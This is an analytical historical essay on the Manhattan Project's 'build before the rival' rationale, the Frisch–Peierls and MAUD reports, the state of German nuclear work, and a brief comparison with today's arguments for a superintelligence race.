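# The Manhattan Project's race rationale as a precedent for acting before rivals

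## The argument for building first and the facts needed to judge it

The Manhattan Project was an American wartime programme, with British and Canadian partners, that made the first atomic bombs. It lasted from 1942 to 1946. American aircraft dropped one of its bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August. The Japanese government decided to surrender on 10 August.

The people who started the project had another enemy in mind. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atomic nucleus, in December 1938, and physicists in Britain and the United States, several of them refugees from Hitler, feared that Germany would make a weapon of it first. Germany did not come close. An American mission code-named Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far German nuclear work had gone. Its members found no trace of even a preliminary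 stage of bomb development, as Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) recount in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

The race rationale behind the Manhattan Project is the argument that a country must build a dangerous technology now because a hostile rival may otherwise get it first.

### The five premises

Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote out the whole argument in a few pages in March 1940. Taken apart, the case that Frisch and Peierls (1940) made in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* comes to five premises and a conclusion:

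1. The weapon is feasible.
2. The rival can build it and probably will.
3. The rival's sole possession of it would be a catastrophe that nobody could undo.
4. Having the weapon ourselves would prevent that catastrophe.
5. If we wait for proof that the rival is building it, we may be too late.

Therefore we should build it now.

Feasibility was the best supported of these, and the test of July 1945 confirmed it. The MAUD Committee (1941), the British body that took up the Birmingham work, began with "more skepticism than belief" but concluded that a uranium bomb was practicable. Its members also drew a conclusion about Germany from their own success, writing that their methods were "likely to suggest themselves to any capable physicist". By that reasoning, every British advance was evidence that Germany had advanced too. The inference was natural but wrong, because according to Popp and colleagues,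 nobody in Germany ever produced an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

Frisch and Peierls made a weaker claim about Germany than later advocates did. They thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the bomb, but in the same passage also thought it "quite possible" that nobody there had yet seen how. Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, went further in the official account he gave after the war, *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947), writing that in 1941 and 1942 the Germans "were believed to be ahead of us".

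A mere possibility can still justify a great effort if the loss is large enough, and here the premise about catastrophe does most of the work. Frisch and Peierls knew of no shelter that would protect a population. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences, in its *Report of the Uranium Committee* of May 1941, concluded that the United States "must not risk giving an enemy nation the advantage" of using fission first. This is the logic of insurance, and it can be put as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the probability that the rival gets the weapon in time to use it, *H* the harm if it alone has the weapon, *q* the share of that harm which a weapon of one's own would avert, and *C* the cost of building. Building is then worthwhile if

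*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

When *H* is enormous, a small *p* is enough. But *p* still matters, because if it is zero, the left side is zero however terrible *H* is. *C* includes money and any dangers that follow from creating the weapon, which the world faces even if the rival was never building one.

Advocates of building the bomb expected different benefits from it. Frisch and Peierls wanted a deterrent that would keep an enemy from using its own bomb. A deterrent has to be ready by the time the enemy can strike, but it does not have to come first. Stimson expected a new instrument for shortening the war. The National Academy's committee expected a lead that would grow over a struggle of "a decade or more". The MAUD Committee thought the effort worthwhile even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, because no nation would want to be without such a weapon. Once Germany turned out to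 have no bomb, only the case for deterring Germany lapsed, and anyone who held the other views still had a reason to continue.

The premise about timing compares how long it takes to build one's own bomb with how much warning one would have of the rival's. Waiting is safe only if the warning is longer. Frisch and Peierls estimated that separating the uranium would take several months at best, and thought it would obviously be too late to start once Germany was known to have a bomb. More than five years passed between their memorandum and the first test. A long building time strengthens the case for starting early on thin evidence. But the rival also needs years to mine uranium, build plants and put its physicists to work, and an observer can look for signs of all this. Frisch and Peierls suggested watching the Czechoslovak uranium mines and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist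 who had invented what they thought was the best method of separation. A government that accepts their premise need not wait for proof before it starts building, but it still has no excuse for not looking for evidence.

### Starting, continuing and using

The question of whether the Manhattan Project was justified covers three decisions: to start it, to continue it and to use the bombs it produced. A person can consistently favour the first and oppose the others. Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to start producing the bomb even if it never intended to attack with it, and warned that the civilian deaths might make the weapon unsuitable for British use. Stimson treated these decisions as one, writing that the common objective throughout the war was "to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it". The administrative arrangements of 1942 also combined them by putting the Military Policy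 Committee, a small group of officers and science administrators, in charge of both making the bombs and planning their use.

The decisions to start building the bomb, to continue and to use it each require different evidence. The decision to start has to be judged on what people knew at the time, so a later discovery that Germany had no bomb programme does not by itself show that they decided badly. The decision to continue has to be reconsidered whenever news of the rival arrives. Using the bomb in 1945 required a different argument because Japan was not the competitor in the race. Stimson argued for using it to end the Pacific war without an invasion, which he had been told might cause over a million American casualties.

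None of the three happened at a single moment. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay that compares the project with work on AI, dates President Roosevelt's approval of an atomic programme to 9 October 1941. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a study for the US Congress, dates his tentative approval of a bomb to January 1942 and the final approval to that December. Historians also dispute when President Truman decided to use it. *Four Days in May* (Malloy, 2009) notes that the nearest thing to a presidential directive is an order that the acting Army chief of staff sent to the air force commander on 25 July 1945.

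The decision to continue is the hardest to assign a date, because a project goes on unless somebody stops it. A stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending or reconsidering the work, would have required someone to decide whether to go on. The National Academy of Sciences committee came close to proposing one in May 1941. It asked for six months of intensified effort and then a review, which might find that vigorous work was "no longer" justified. But the reviewers were to weigh the experimental results against other military demands on physicists, without considering whether Germany was building a bomb.

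### The physics

When a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split into two parts of comparable size. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction.

Natural uranium will not do this unaided. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Only 0.7 per cent is the lighter form, uranium-235, which splits readily. A bomb needs nearly pure uranium-235, and Frisch and Peierls worked out why in the technical half of their memorandum. Earlier schemes relied on slowed neutrons, whose number takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). By then the heat has blown the uranium apart with no more force than an ordinary explosive. Frisch and Peierls estimated that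 fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 would multiply by the same factor in four billionths of a second. At that rate the descendants of one neutron would outnumber the atoms in a kilogram of uranium within about a quarter of a millionth of a second, before the metal had time to fly apart.

Separating out the uranium-235 is called enrichment. The two forms of uranium are chemically alike and differ in weight by little more than one per cent, so each pass through a separating plant separates them only slightly, and the plant must repeat the process many times.

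The amount of uranium a bomb needs depends on the critical mass, above which fission produces more neutrons than escape. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. A bomb-maker therefore keeps two smaller pieces apart and brings them together quickly. Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass at 600 grams. The National Academy of Sciences (1941), in its third report that November, gave only a range of 2 to 100 kilograms. The plant that eventually supplied the uranium bomb had produced about 70 kilograms by mid-August 1945, which Popp and colleagues count as enough for one weapon.

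Frisch and Peierls mistakenly estimated the critical mass at about a pound and concluded that a German separation plant might be too small to attract attention. A bomb that needed so little material would be quick to make and easy to hide, so the early error made the race rationale's premises about the rival and about timing look stronger.

The second route to a bomb uses plutonium made in a nuclear reactor, so it needs no enriched uranium. In a reactor, then called a pile, natural uranium sits in a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen). The moderator slows the neutrons so that uranium-238 captures fewer of them, leaving enough to sustain a controlled chain reaction. Some of the uranium-238 still absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which also splits readily. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate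 it from the uranium, though the fuel is so radioactive that they must work by remote control. A reactor yields about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so the three American production reactors, at 250 megawatts each, made roughly 560 grams a day. The Nagasaki bomb held 6.3 kilograms, or about eleven days' output.

Making fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, was the main obstacle for any country that wanted a bomb. The two relevant fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium.

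### Chronology and scale

The dates below come mostly from Stine, Belfield, Popp and colleagues, and the American Institute of Physics guide *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to Roosevelt on the danger of a German bomb |
| September 1939 | War begins in Europe; the German army takes over the Uranium Club, the German fission programme |
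| October 1939 | The first American committee on uranium begins work |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt approves an atomic programme |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war |
| June 1942 | Albert Speer, the German munitions minister, concludes that pursuing a bomb is futile |
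| August 1942 | The Manhattan Project formally begins |
| December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction; Roosevelt gives final approval for a bomb |
| June 1944 | The Allies land in Normandy; the project's workforce peaks |
| September 1944 | The first plutonium production reactor starts up |
| May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| July 1945 | The first test explosion, in New Mexico |
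| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

The Manhattan Project was a crash programme, given very large resources in order to reach a technology as early as possible. It had cost about 2 billion dollars by the end of the war, and Stine puts the total for 1942 to 1946 at 2.2 billion. The first estimate, for the years to 1944, was about 148 million. In its peak year the project took 0.4 per cent of American gross domestic product and 1 per cent of federal spending. That was a large amount for a weapon that might not work, though the B-29 bomber programme cost more, about 3 billion dollars according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's history, *The Manhattan Project*.

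Most of the money went to producing fissile material. Popp and colleagues estimate that the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, $390 million. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, cost about $74 million through the end of 1945.

Very few people were in a position to ask whether the race rationale still held. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that employment reached 125,310 in June 1944. Less than two years earlier, the project had existed mainly on paper. Turnover was so high that about 485,000 people had worked on it by August 1945, Wellerstein estimates, or roughly one American in 250. *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* (Nuclear Museum) notes that the vast majority did not know what the work was for. Congress knew little more, including the leaders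 who gave the War Department what Stine calls a "blank check" in February 1944.

The timing of the spending matters as much as the total. Monthly figures from the official history, which the historian Stan Norris posted beneath Wellerstein's article, add up to $16 million for 1942, $345 million for 1943 and $939 million for 1944, and peak in August 1944. More than four-fifths of the money was spent after the beginning of 1944, so the decision to continue the project involved far more money than the decision to start it.

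### The same argument about superintelligence

Some writers and officials now make the same argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. They hold that it is feasible, that China may build it, and that whoever has it first could gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which opposes such a race, reports that a US congressional commission in 2024 called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach human-level general AI. In the same year the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. In this debate, "acting decisively" can mean building superintelligence first, or it can mean giving it authority first, for instance by letting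 AI systems take military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, before the rival's systems do. A government could build superintelligence and still refuse to give it that authority, much as Frisch and Peierls would have built the bomb without meaning to attack with it. The premise that having the technology ourselves would prevent the catastrophe is also less secure for superintelligence than for the bomb, because it assumes that the builders can control what they build.

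## How fear of a German bomb led to the decision to build, 1939 to 1942

Fear of a German bomb first led to an attempt to keep German physicists from learning how to make one. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had worked in Berlin and left after Hitler took power, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, he saw that a bomb might be possible if each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, and he urged his colleagues to keep their experiments secret. Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy, dismissed the idea.

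Weart's *Scientists with a secret* quotes Szilard's recollection that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking every precaution. Over the next three years, British and American officials adopted Szilard's kind of caution, assuming that a uranium bomb would work and that Germany might build one.

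### Why the refugees found the fear credible

The physicists who raised the alarm knew the Nazi regime and its laboratories at first hand. Germany had been a driving force in nuclear physics and chemistry until Nazi persecution pushed many young scholars abroad (Lee 2022, *Crucial?*). Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Robert Oppenheimer were among the Manhattan Project scientists who had trained in Germany, according to Houghton's history of American atomic intelligence, *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013). They admired many of the physicists who had stayed in Germany, above all Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate whom they expected to lead any German bomb project.

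The events of 1939 added to the fear of a German bomb. German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, just as the Columbia physicists were finishing their first papers on fission neutrons. In June Siegfried Flügge, an assistant to Otto Hahn, published an article on the explosive potential of nuclear energy, and in August he wrote a popular version for a German newspaper. Heisenberg toured American universities that summer, turned down several job offers and went home. Most of the colleagues who had urged him to stay concluded that he would do whatever his country needed in the coming war.

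The refugees knew from this evidence that German physicists were capable of work on a bomb, but had learned very little about whether they were doing it. Some of the evidence even made a German bomb seem less likely. Flügge's newspaper article suggests that nobody in authority yet thought the subject worth hiding, and Germany had lost many talented physicists, including the refugees themselves. Still, even a small chance of a German bomb was frightening, because the refugees had good reason to think that Hitler would use one if he got it.

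### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris team was also likely to look for neutrons from fission, and warned him that physicists might have to withhold their results. By mid-March the Columbia group had found about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible. Szilard and his friends persuaded Fermi to delay publication. They also won support from two leading British physicists and a rival laboratory in Washington. Under their scheme, authors would still send papers to the journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

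Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. They also feared losing credit and money to whoever published first, and they thought a bomb was many years away. On 22 April the journal *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. According to Weart, that paper led George Thomson, a physicist in London, to alert the British government, and led three German scientists to write to their authorities, one to the education ministry and two jointly to the War Office. These approaches helped to start official research in both countries.

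Szilard had more success in keeping fission research secret in 1940. American officials would not impose secrecy but suggested that the physicists might censor themselves, and he had already begun by withholding his own paper on reactors. Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite would work as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, took Szilard's side. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption, gave up on carbon and from then on depended on scarce heavy water. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Two Berkeley physicists then published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its importance. Protests over their paper helped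 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to set up a voluntary review system that soon covered all American work on fission.

Szilard therefore failed to hide the possibility of a chain reaction, but he helped hide two facts that anyone building a reactor for weapons would want to know. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But once physicists on both sides had stopped publishing, they could no longer judge a rival's progress by reading the journals.

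### The letter to Roosevelt

In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* of 2 August, Einstein (1939) made a modest request of President Roosevelt. He proposed that Roosevelt appoint a trusted person to keep the government in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and speed up the university experiments, partly with money from private donors. He did not ask for a programme to build a bomb. Szilard had drafted the letter and needed Einstein's fame to get it read. It described a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium as almost certain to be achieved soon, but a bomb only as "conceivable—though much less certain". Such a bomb might destroy a port if carried there by ship, but might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

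The letter contained two pieces of evidence about Germany. Einstein understood that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He also wrote that the son of a senior German official, Ernst von Weizsäcker, was attached to the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin, where researchers were repeating some of the American work on uranium. The halt in sales was consistent with a bomb project, but also with research on nuclear power or ordinary stockpiling before a war. The family connection explained how the government might have heard about uranium. The experiments did not clearly put Germany ahead, since they repeated American work. Houghton summarises the letter as a warning that Germany might soon be dangerously ahead, but Einstein made no such comparison.

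Alexander Sachs, an informal adviser to Roosevelt, raised the matter with him in October. By Sachs's account, Roosevelt understood that the aim was to see "that the Nazis don't blow us up". Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee first met on 21 October, and its report of 1 November mentioned both atomic power and a bomb. According to Smyth's official account of the project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the report recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. The first government appropriation was $6,000.

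In April 1940 the committee learned that the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute had begun an extensive programme of uranium research, and the Nuclear Museum reports that the committee's work gained momentum as a result. The news matched what Peter Debye, the institute's Dutch former director, had told American colleagues after arriving that January. He said that he had been forced out and not told about the work, but had noticed nearly every German expert on atomic physics or isotope separation going in and out of the building. This was better evidence than anything in Einstein's letter, but it led to little government spending. Houghton cites an estimate by General Leslie Groves, who later ran the Manhattan Project, that the government had spent only about $300,000 on fission research by November 1941.

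### A bomb small enough to build

Until 1940 most physicists who thought about a bomb imagined tons of natural uranium, which could not have worked. Frisch and Peierls instead asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. The answer depended on how far a fast neutron travels through the metal before it splits a nucleus. They had no measurement for fast neutrons, so they assumed a fission cross-section, the effective target size of a nucleus, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. This gave an average path of 2.6 centimetres. They calculated that the critical radius was 0.8 times that path, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

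The critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had assumed too large a cross-section, so in their calculation neutrons travelled too short a distance before hitting a nucleus. The real sphere has about four times the radius they calculated. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, and the metal is also denser than they assumed, the sphere weighs about eighty times as much.

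The error greatly shortened the estimated time needed to make a bomb. Frisch and Peierls proposed a separation plant of about 100,000 tubes that would produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. They thought a kilogram would be enough for a bomb, so by their estimate the plant could supply one every ten days. At the same rate, 50 kilograms would have taken about 500 days. They called the critical size the only uncertainty, warned that a larger one would make the bomb harder to build, and asked for immediate steps to separate enough uranium to settle the question.

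Frisch and Peierls had no information about a German bomb project, or any sign that anyone else had thought of the idea. They argued that if Germany had the weapon or was going to get it, the most effective reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* says this anticipated mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a counter-threat deters only an enemy who believes it and who cannot destroy the opposing bombs first.

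Frisch and Peierls were enemy aliens with little access to government, so their head of department passed the paper to Henry Tizard, who chaired a committee on air defence. Tizard told the War Cabinet that the work was very unlikely to produce anything of real military significance. The paper nonetheless led to the MAUD Committee, which commissioned research at four universities and at Imperial Chemical Industries. Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, calls the memorandum the turning point, since British work had slackened after discouraging early results. Frisch and Peierls feared Germany but had no news from there, and their calculation revived the work.

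### The MAUD report

Brown's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* recounts that by the spring of 1941 James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a member of the committee, had realised that a nuclear bomb was not only possible but inevitable. The committee's report that July was far more definite than anything before it, describing a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and the destructive effect of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and industrial engineers estimated that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The estimate of the uranium-235 needed was roughly ten times the earlier Birmingham figure but still far too low.

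The MAUD Committee's only intelligence about German work was that Germany had taken great trouble to obtain heavy water. The members had once thought heavy water might be very important, but had since concluded that it was useful only in processes of no immediate value in the war. By their own analysis, this evidence suggested that German work was not leading towards a bomb. But they argued that the Germans might by then have realised heavy water's limits too, and that any capable physicist was likely to think of the British approach.

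Their own report contained a counterexample a few pages later, where the members noted that the Americans, who had Fermi, Szilard and the same published papers, were directing most of their effort to producing energy rather than building a bomb. Capable physicists could evidently work on uranium for two years without taking the British route. The members saw this as a reason to send people to Washington, but they drew no conclusion from it about German research.

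Prime Minister Winston Churchill decided to go ahead before the official recommendations reached him, after what Fakley describes as a great deal of unofficial lobbying. The government set up an organisation under the cover name Tube Alloys. The immediate commitment was limited because the committee did not expect very large spending until a 20-stage model of the separation plant had passed its tests.

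### The academy reports and the meeting of 9 October 1941

American scientists had been more cautious. The National Academy of Sciences committee, led by the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton, concentrated in its first report, of 17 May 1941, on achieving a chain reaction in ordinary uranium. Its members thought the earliest military use might be scattering radioactive material from aircraft, not before 1943, and that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945". They offered no evidence about Germany. A second report, in July, disappointed Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American defence research.

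Several days later Bush received a draft of the MAUD report. *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, credits the report with reviving the American effort, because it offered specific plans from scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt respected. Compton's committee had made the better forecast, but the more optimistic MAUD report prevailed. Bush's colleague, the chemist James Conant, had been sceptical. According to the Nuclear Museum, he responded to the new plans in September by saying that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first". Conant reached that conclusion in response to a definite design, without any new report from Germany.

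Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October, before Compton's committee had checked the British findings. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, they discussed the British results, the likely cost and duration of the project, and how uncertain everything still was. Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development, and to get his permission before starting production. He also let Bush explore construction needs with the Army and asked him to draft a letter opening talks with the British government. A few senior people would handle policy: Wallace, Stimson, Bush, Conant and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall.

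Historians can date the decision differently because the 9 October meeting set the direction but left the expensive step for later. Reed notes that the official historians, Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, place the fundamental decision on that date, and that the brief "OK" Roosevelt later sent Bush was not an official go-ahead.

The third report of Compton's National Academy of Sciences committee followed on 6 November. It gave a very wide range for the critical mass because the committee did not know the fission cross-section for fast neutrons. Its two main estimates of the cross-section, 0.5 and 3 times 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, were both well below the figure Frisch and Peierls had assumed. The committee expected bombs in three or four years if the country made every possible effort, at a cost of $50 million to $100 million for the separation plant and about $30 million for the rest.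 The United States was not yet at war with Germany, and the main text mentioned Germany only as a target. The committee estimated that 1 to 10 tons of uranium-235 could do the work of the 500,000 tons of TNT bombs needed to devastate German military and industrial objectives.

### The handover to the Army

After Pearl Harbor, the project no longer lacked money or urgency. On 9 March 1942 Bush (1942), in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, reported that the explosive now seemed more powerful than he had believed in October, that less of it would be needed, and that production looked more certain. He recommended handing the whole project to the War Department once the best methods were ready for production, which he expected by the next summer. He wrote that the country might be in a race with Germany, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps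 to find out.

Two days later Roosevelt replied in *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush* (1942) that the work should go ahead with due regard to time, which was "very much of the essence". He agreed to the transfer if the War Department could guarantee absolute secrecy. He did not ask Bush to find out about the German programme.

Bush and Conant sent Roosevelt the plan for full-scale production on 17 June. In it they predicted a bomb by early 1944, and Roosevelt approved it with his initials. By August the Army had taken over the project. The contracts Bush had listed in March came to about $2.6 million. In December, writing for the Military Policy Committee in *Present Status and Future Program*, Bush (1942) asked for at least another $315 million.

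Alarming reports circulated among the scientists in these months. In December 1941 Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia, passed on British reports that the Germans were using heavy hydrogen from Norway to make a substance that Compton thought could only be meant for a reactor. On 1 June 1942 Szilard told Compton of a rumour, passed through several people, that the Germans had achieved a chain reaction. Compton told Bush on 22 June that he saw little hope of catching up with Germany unless its scientists had missed something or military action delayed them. By then Bush and Conant had already submitted their plan. Houghton argues that the scientists' fear was reasonable at the time and that it mainly pushed them and the government to organise atomic intelligence.

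### What moved each commitment

| Commitment | What had changed about feasibility | What was new about Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium Committee and $6,000, autumn 1939 | A chain reaction looked likely, a bomb much less so | Uranium sales stopped; experiments in Berlin |
| Research under the MAUD Committee, 1940 | A kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough | Nothing |
| Faster American research, April 1940 | Little | A large uranium programme in Berlin |
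| British go-ahead, summer 1941 | A design, a cost and a date | Interest in heavy water, which the committee thought of little use for a bomb |
| American research at full speed, October 1941 | The British findings | Nothing in the official account of the meeting |
| Full production under the Army, summer 1942 | More power from less material | Rumours and second-hand reports |

The American steps of 1939 and 1940 depended most on news from Germany and cost the least. The large commitments came after scientists had become more confident that the bomb would work. American entry into the war also mattered, because it made more money available and made every delay seem dangerous. The fear of Germany was sincere. Szilard, Frisch and Peierls would hardly have pressed so hard without it, and Lee describes it as feeding the British work after the memorandum. Fear gave people a constant reason to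 act, but technical progress largely determined when governments acted and how much they spent.

Technical progress also strengthened the fear. The chance of a German bomb can be written as the product of three probabilities: that a bomb is feasible, that Germany would see how to build it and make a serious attempt, and that the attempt would succeed in time. Suppose that British experiments raise the first from 10 per cent to 90 per cent while the others stay the same. The chance of a German bomb then rises ninefold, although nobody has learned anything about Germany. This inference is legitimate because the physics is the same in both countries. The mistake was to treat success at home as settling the second probability too, when it did not show that German physicists had asked the right question or that their government would fund the work.

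The scientists then also assumed that Germany had a head start. Germans had discovered fission, and the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute had been working on uranium since at least the spring of 1940. By 1942, Houghton reports, American scientists agreed that they were behind, and their estimates of the gap ranged from six months to three years. But news of fission's discovery had reached American physicists within weeks, and the German army's programme began only a month before the Uranium Committee first met. Most of the supposed lead rested on the belief that the Germans had made good use of the two years that the Americans had largely wasted. That belief was false, and nobody in Washington had evidence for it.

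### No stopping rule and no agreed purpose

Officials built checks into the programme, but only technical ones. In November 1941 the academy committee reviewed the bomb's chances of success, destructive effect, timing and cost. Roosevelt ordered officials to return to him before starting production, which gave him a chance to stop on the same grounds. None of these checks required anyone to ask whether Germany was still a competitor, so none could serve as a rule for when to stop racing.

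The governments' interest in the bomb also went beyond deterrence. Frisch and Peierls had argued for it as a deterrent, and Roosevelt's reported remark to Sachs is close to that argument. But the MAUD Committee recommended the bomb as likely to produce "decisive results in the war", and Compton's committee had calculated how much uranium it would take to destroy German industry. The production plan that Roosevelt approved in June 1942 described the plants, the organisation and the expected explosive power in detail, but did not specify whether the bomb was meant to deter Germany or to attack an enemy. It left military uses to a committee to be formed later.

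## What Germany was doing and what the Allies knew about it

In June 1942, the month Roosevelt approved full production, Albert Speer concluded that it was futile for Germany to pursue a bomb. American officials did not know this, and for the next two and a half years they searched for a large German bomb programme that did not exist.

### The Uranium Club

Abraham Esau, who headed physics in the Reich Research Council, convened a group of scientists in April 1939 to explore the newly discovered source of energy. When war broke out, General Karl Becker, the head of the Army Ordnance Office, put the group, known as the Uranium Club, under his office. Becker was a trained chemist and might have pushed the work, but he killed himself in April 1940 after the high command blamed his office for a shortage of ammunition. His successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no ties to science. Kurt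 Diebner, who ran the project day to day, held the lowest civil-service rank open to an academic, and Popp and colleagues conclude that his superiors gave him no real support.

Heisenberg supplied the theory, which dealt with reactors. His 42-page report contained half a page on an explosive made of almost pure uranium-235, and the explosive he described was a reactor running out of control.

In Hamburg the chemist Paul Harteck and his colleague Wilhelm Groth tried to enrich uranium, first with Clusius's separation tube, the method that Frisch and Peierls had thought best. It worked badly with uranium hexafluoride, the only practical gaseous compound of uranium, and they gave it up in the autumn of 1941. They then turned to centrifuges based on a design by the American Jesse Beams. Beams studied their work after the war and judged that they had finished far behind where the Americans had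 been at the end of 1943, when the Manhattan Project dropped centrifuges.

The Army Ordnance Office made its main technical choice in May 1940, when it settled on heavy water instead of graphite as the moderator for a reactor. Heisenberg doubted that graphite would work, because carbon absorbs some neutrons and impurities such as boron absorb more. Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested the purest graphite they could get, and their result suggested that a graphite reactor would be enormous or impossible. Popp and colleagues cite newer work that found this measurement correct for German graphite, which was less pure than American graphite, though historians had long treated the measurement as a blunder. Even so, if Szilard had not kept the American result out of print, the Germans would have learned from it that purer graphite was worth making.

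Heavy water was scarce. The only large plant was in Norway, which Germany had occupied, and it initially produced 10 kilograms a month. Harteck's improved process eventually raised output to 180 kilograms a month. Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, contained about 1,400 kilograms. An American heavy-water reactor that started up in 1944 used 6,300 kilograms and ran at only 300 kilowatts. At that power, the reactor would have taken more than 75 years to make the plutonium for one Nagasaki bomb.

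The two countries' reactor experiments were roughly level until the middle of 1942. In about May, a pile built by Heisenberg and Robert Döpel in Leipzig multiplied neutrons, and Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the same result a few weeks later. Neither pile could sustain a chain reaction. The Americans then built on a much larger scale. Fermi's reactor of December 1942 contained more than 350,000 kilograms of graphite, and a year later the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge held 100,000 kilograms of uranium metal. Germany produced about 13,700 kilograms of the metal during the entire war.

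### The Army's report and the meeting with Speer

In December 1941, with the campaign in Russia going badly, German authorities ordered an end to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The Army decided to return the uranium work to the Reich Research Council, and the Ordnance Office summarized the work in a report for a conference in February 1942.

The report contains more than a hundred pages of technical material, based on 140 secret reports, but describes no work on an explosive made from "element 94", or plutonium. Its opening and closing pages discuss such an explosive at length, and their readers could easily have thought that Germany was on the way to a bomb. The report covers slow neutrons splitting uranium-235 and fast neutrons splitting uranium-238, but not fast neutrons splitting uranium-235, which is how a uranium bomb works. Its plans put a working reactor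 first, followed by its use for ship propulsion and power. It says that the prospects for an explosive could not yet be reliably assessed.

The evidence about Speer's meeting with the scientists in June is thinner. Popp and colleagues rely on Speer's 1969 memoirs for his conclusion that a bomb was futile. Houghton, drawing on Compton's memoirs, gives a compatible account in which the German scientists decided that separating uranium was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for ships. Speer then backed the V-2 rocket.

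Budgets are better evidence of Germany's priorities than recollections of meetings. The V-2 cost about 2 billion marks, roughly 200 times the estimated 10 million spent on the whole uranium project. In a 1967 interview, Heisenberg recalled the uranium project costing only about 5 million. At the 1940 exchange rate, 10 million marks was worth 4 million dollars, about half of what one Oak Ridge plant spent on electricity.

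### Whether Germany could have built a bomb

Popp and colleagues also asked what Germany could have achieved if its leaders had wanted a bomb from the start. They based their estimates of costs, labour and construction times on the Manhattan Project and the V-2 programme. They reasoned that to change the course of the war, Germany would have needed several bombs before the Normandy landings of June 1944, or at the latest before the fighting reached German soil at the end of that year.

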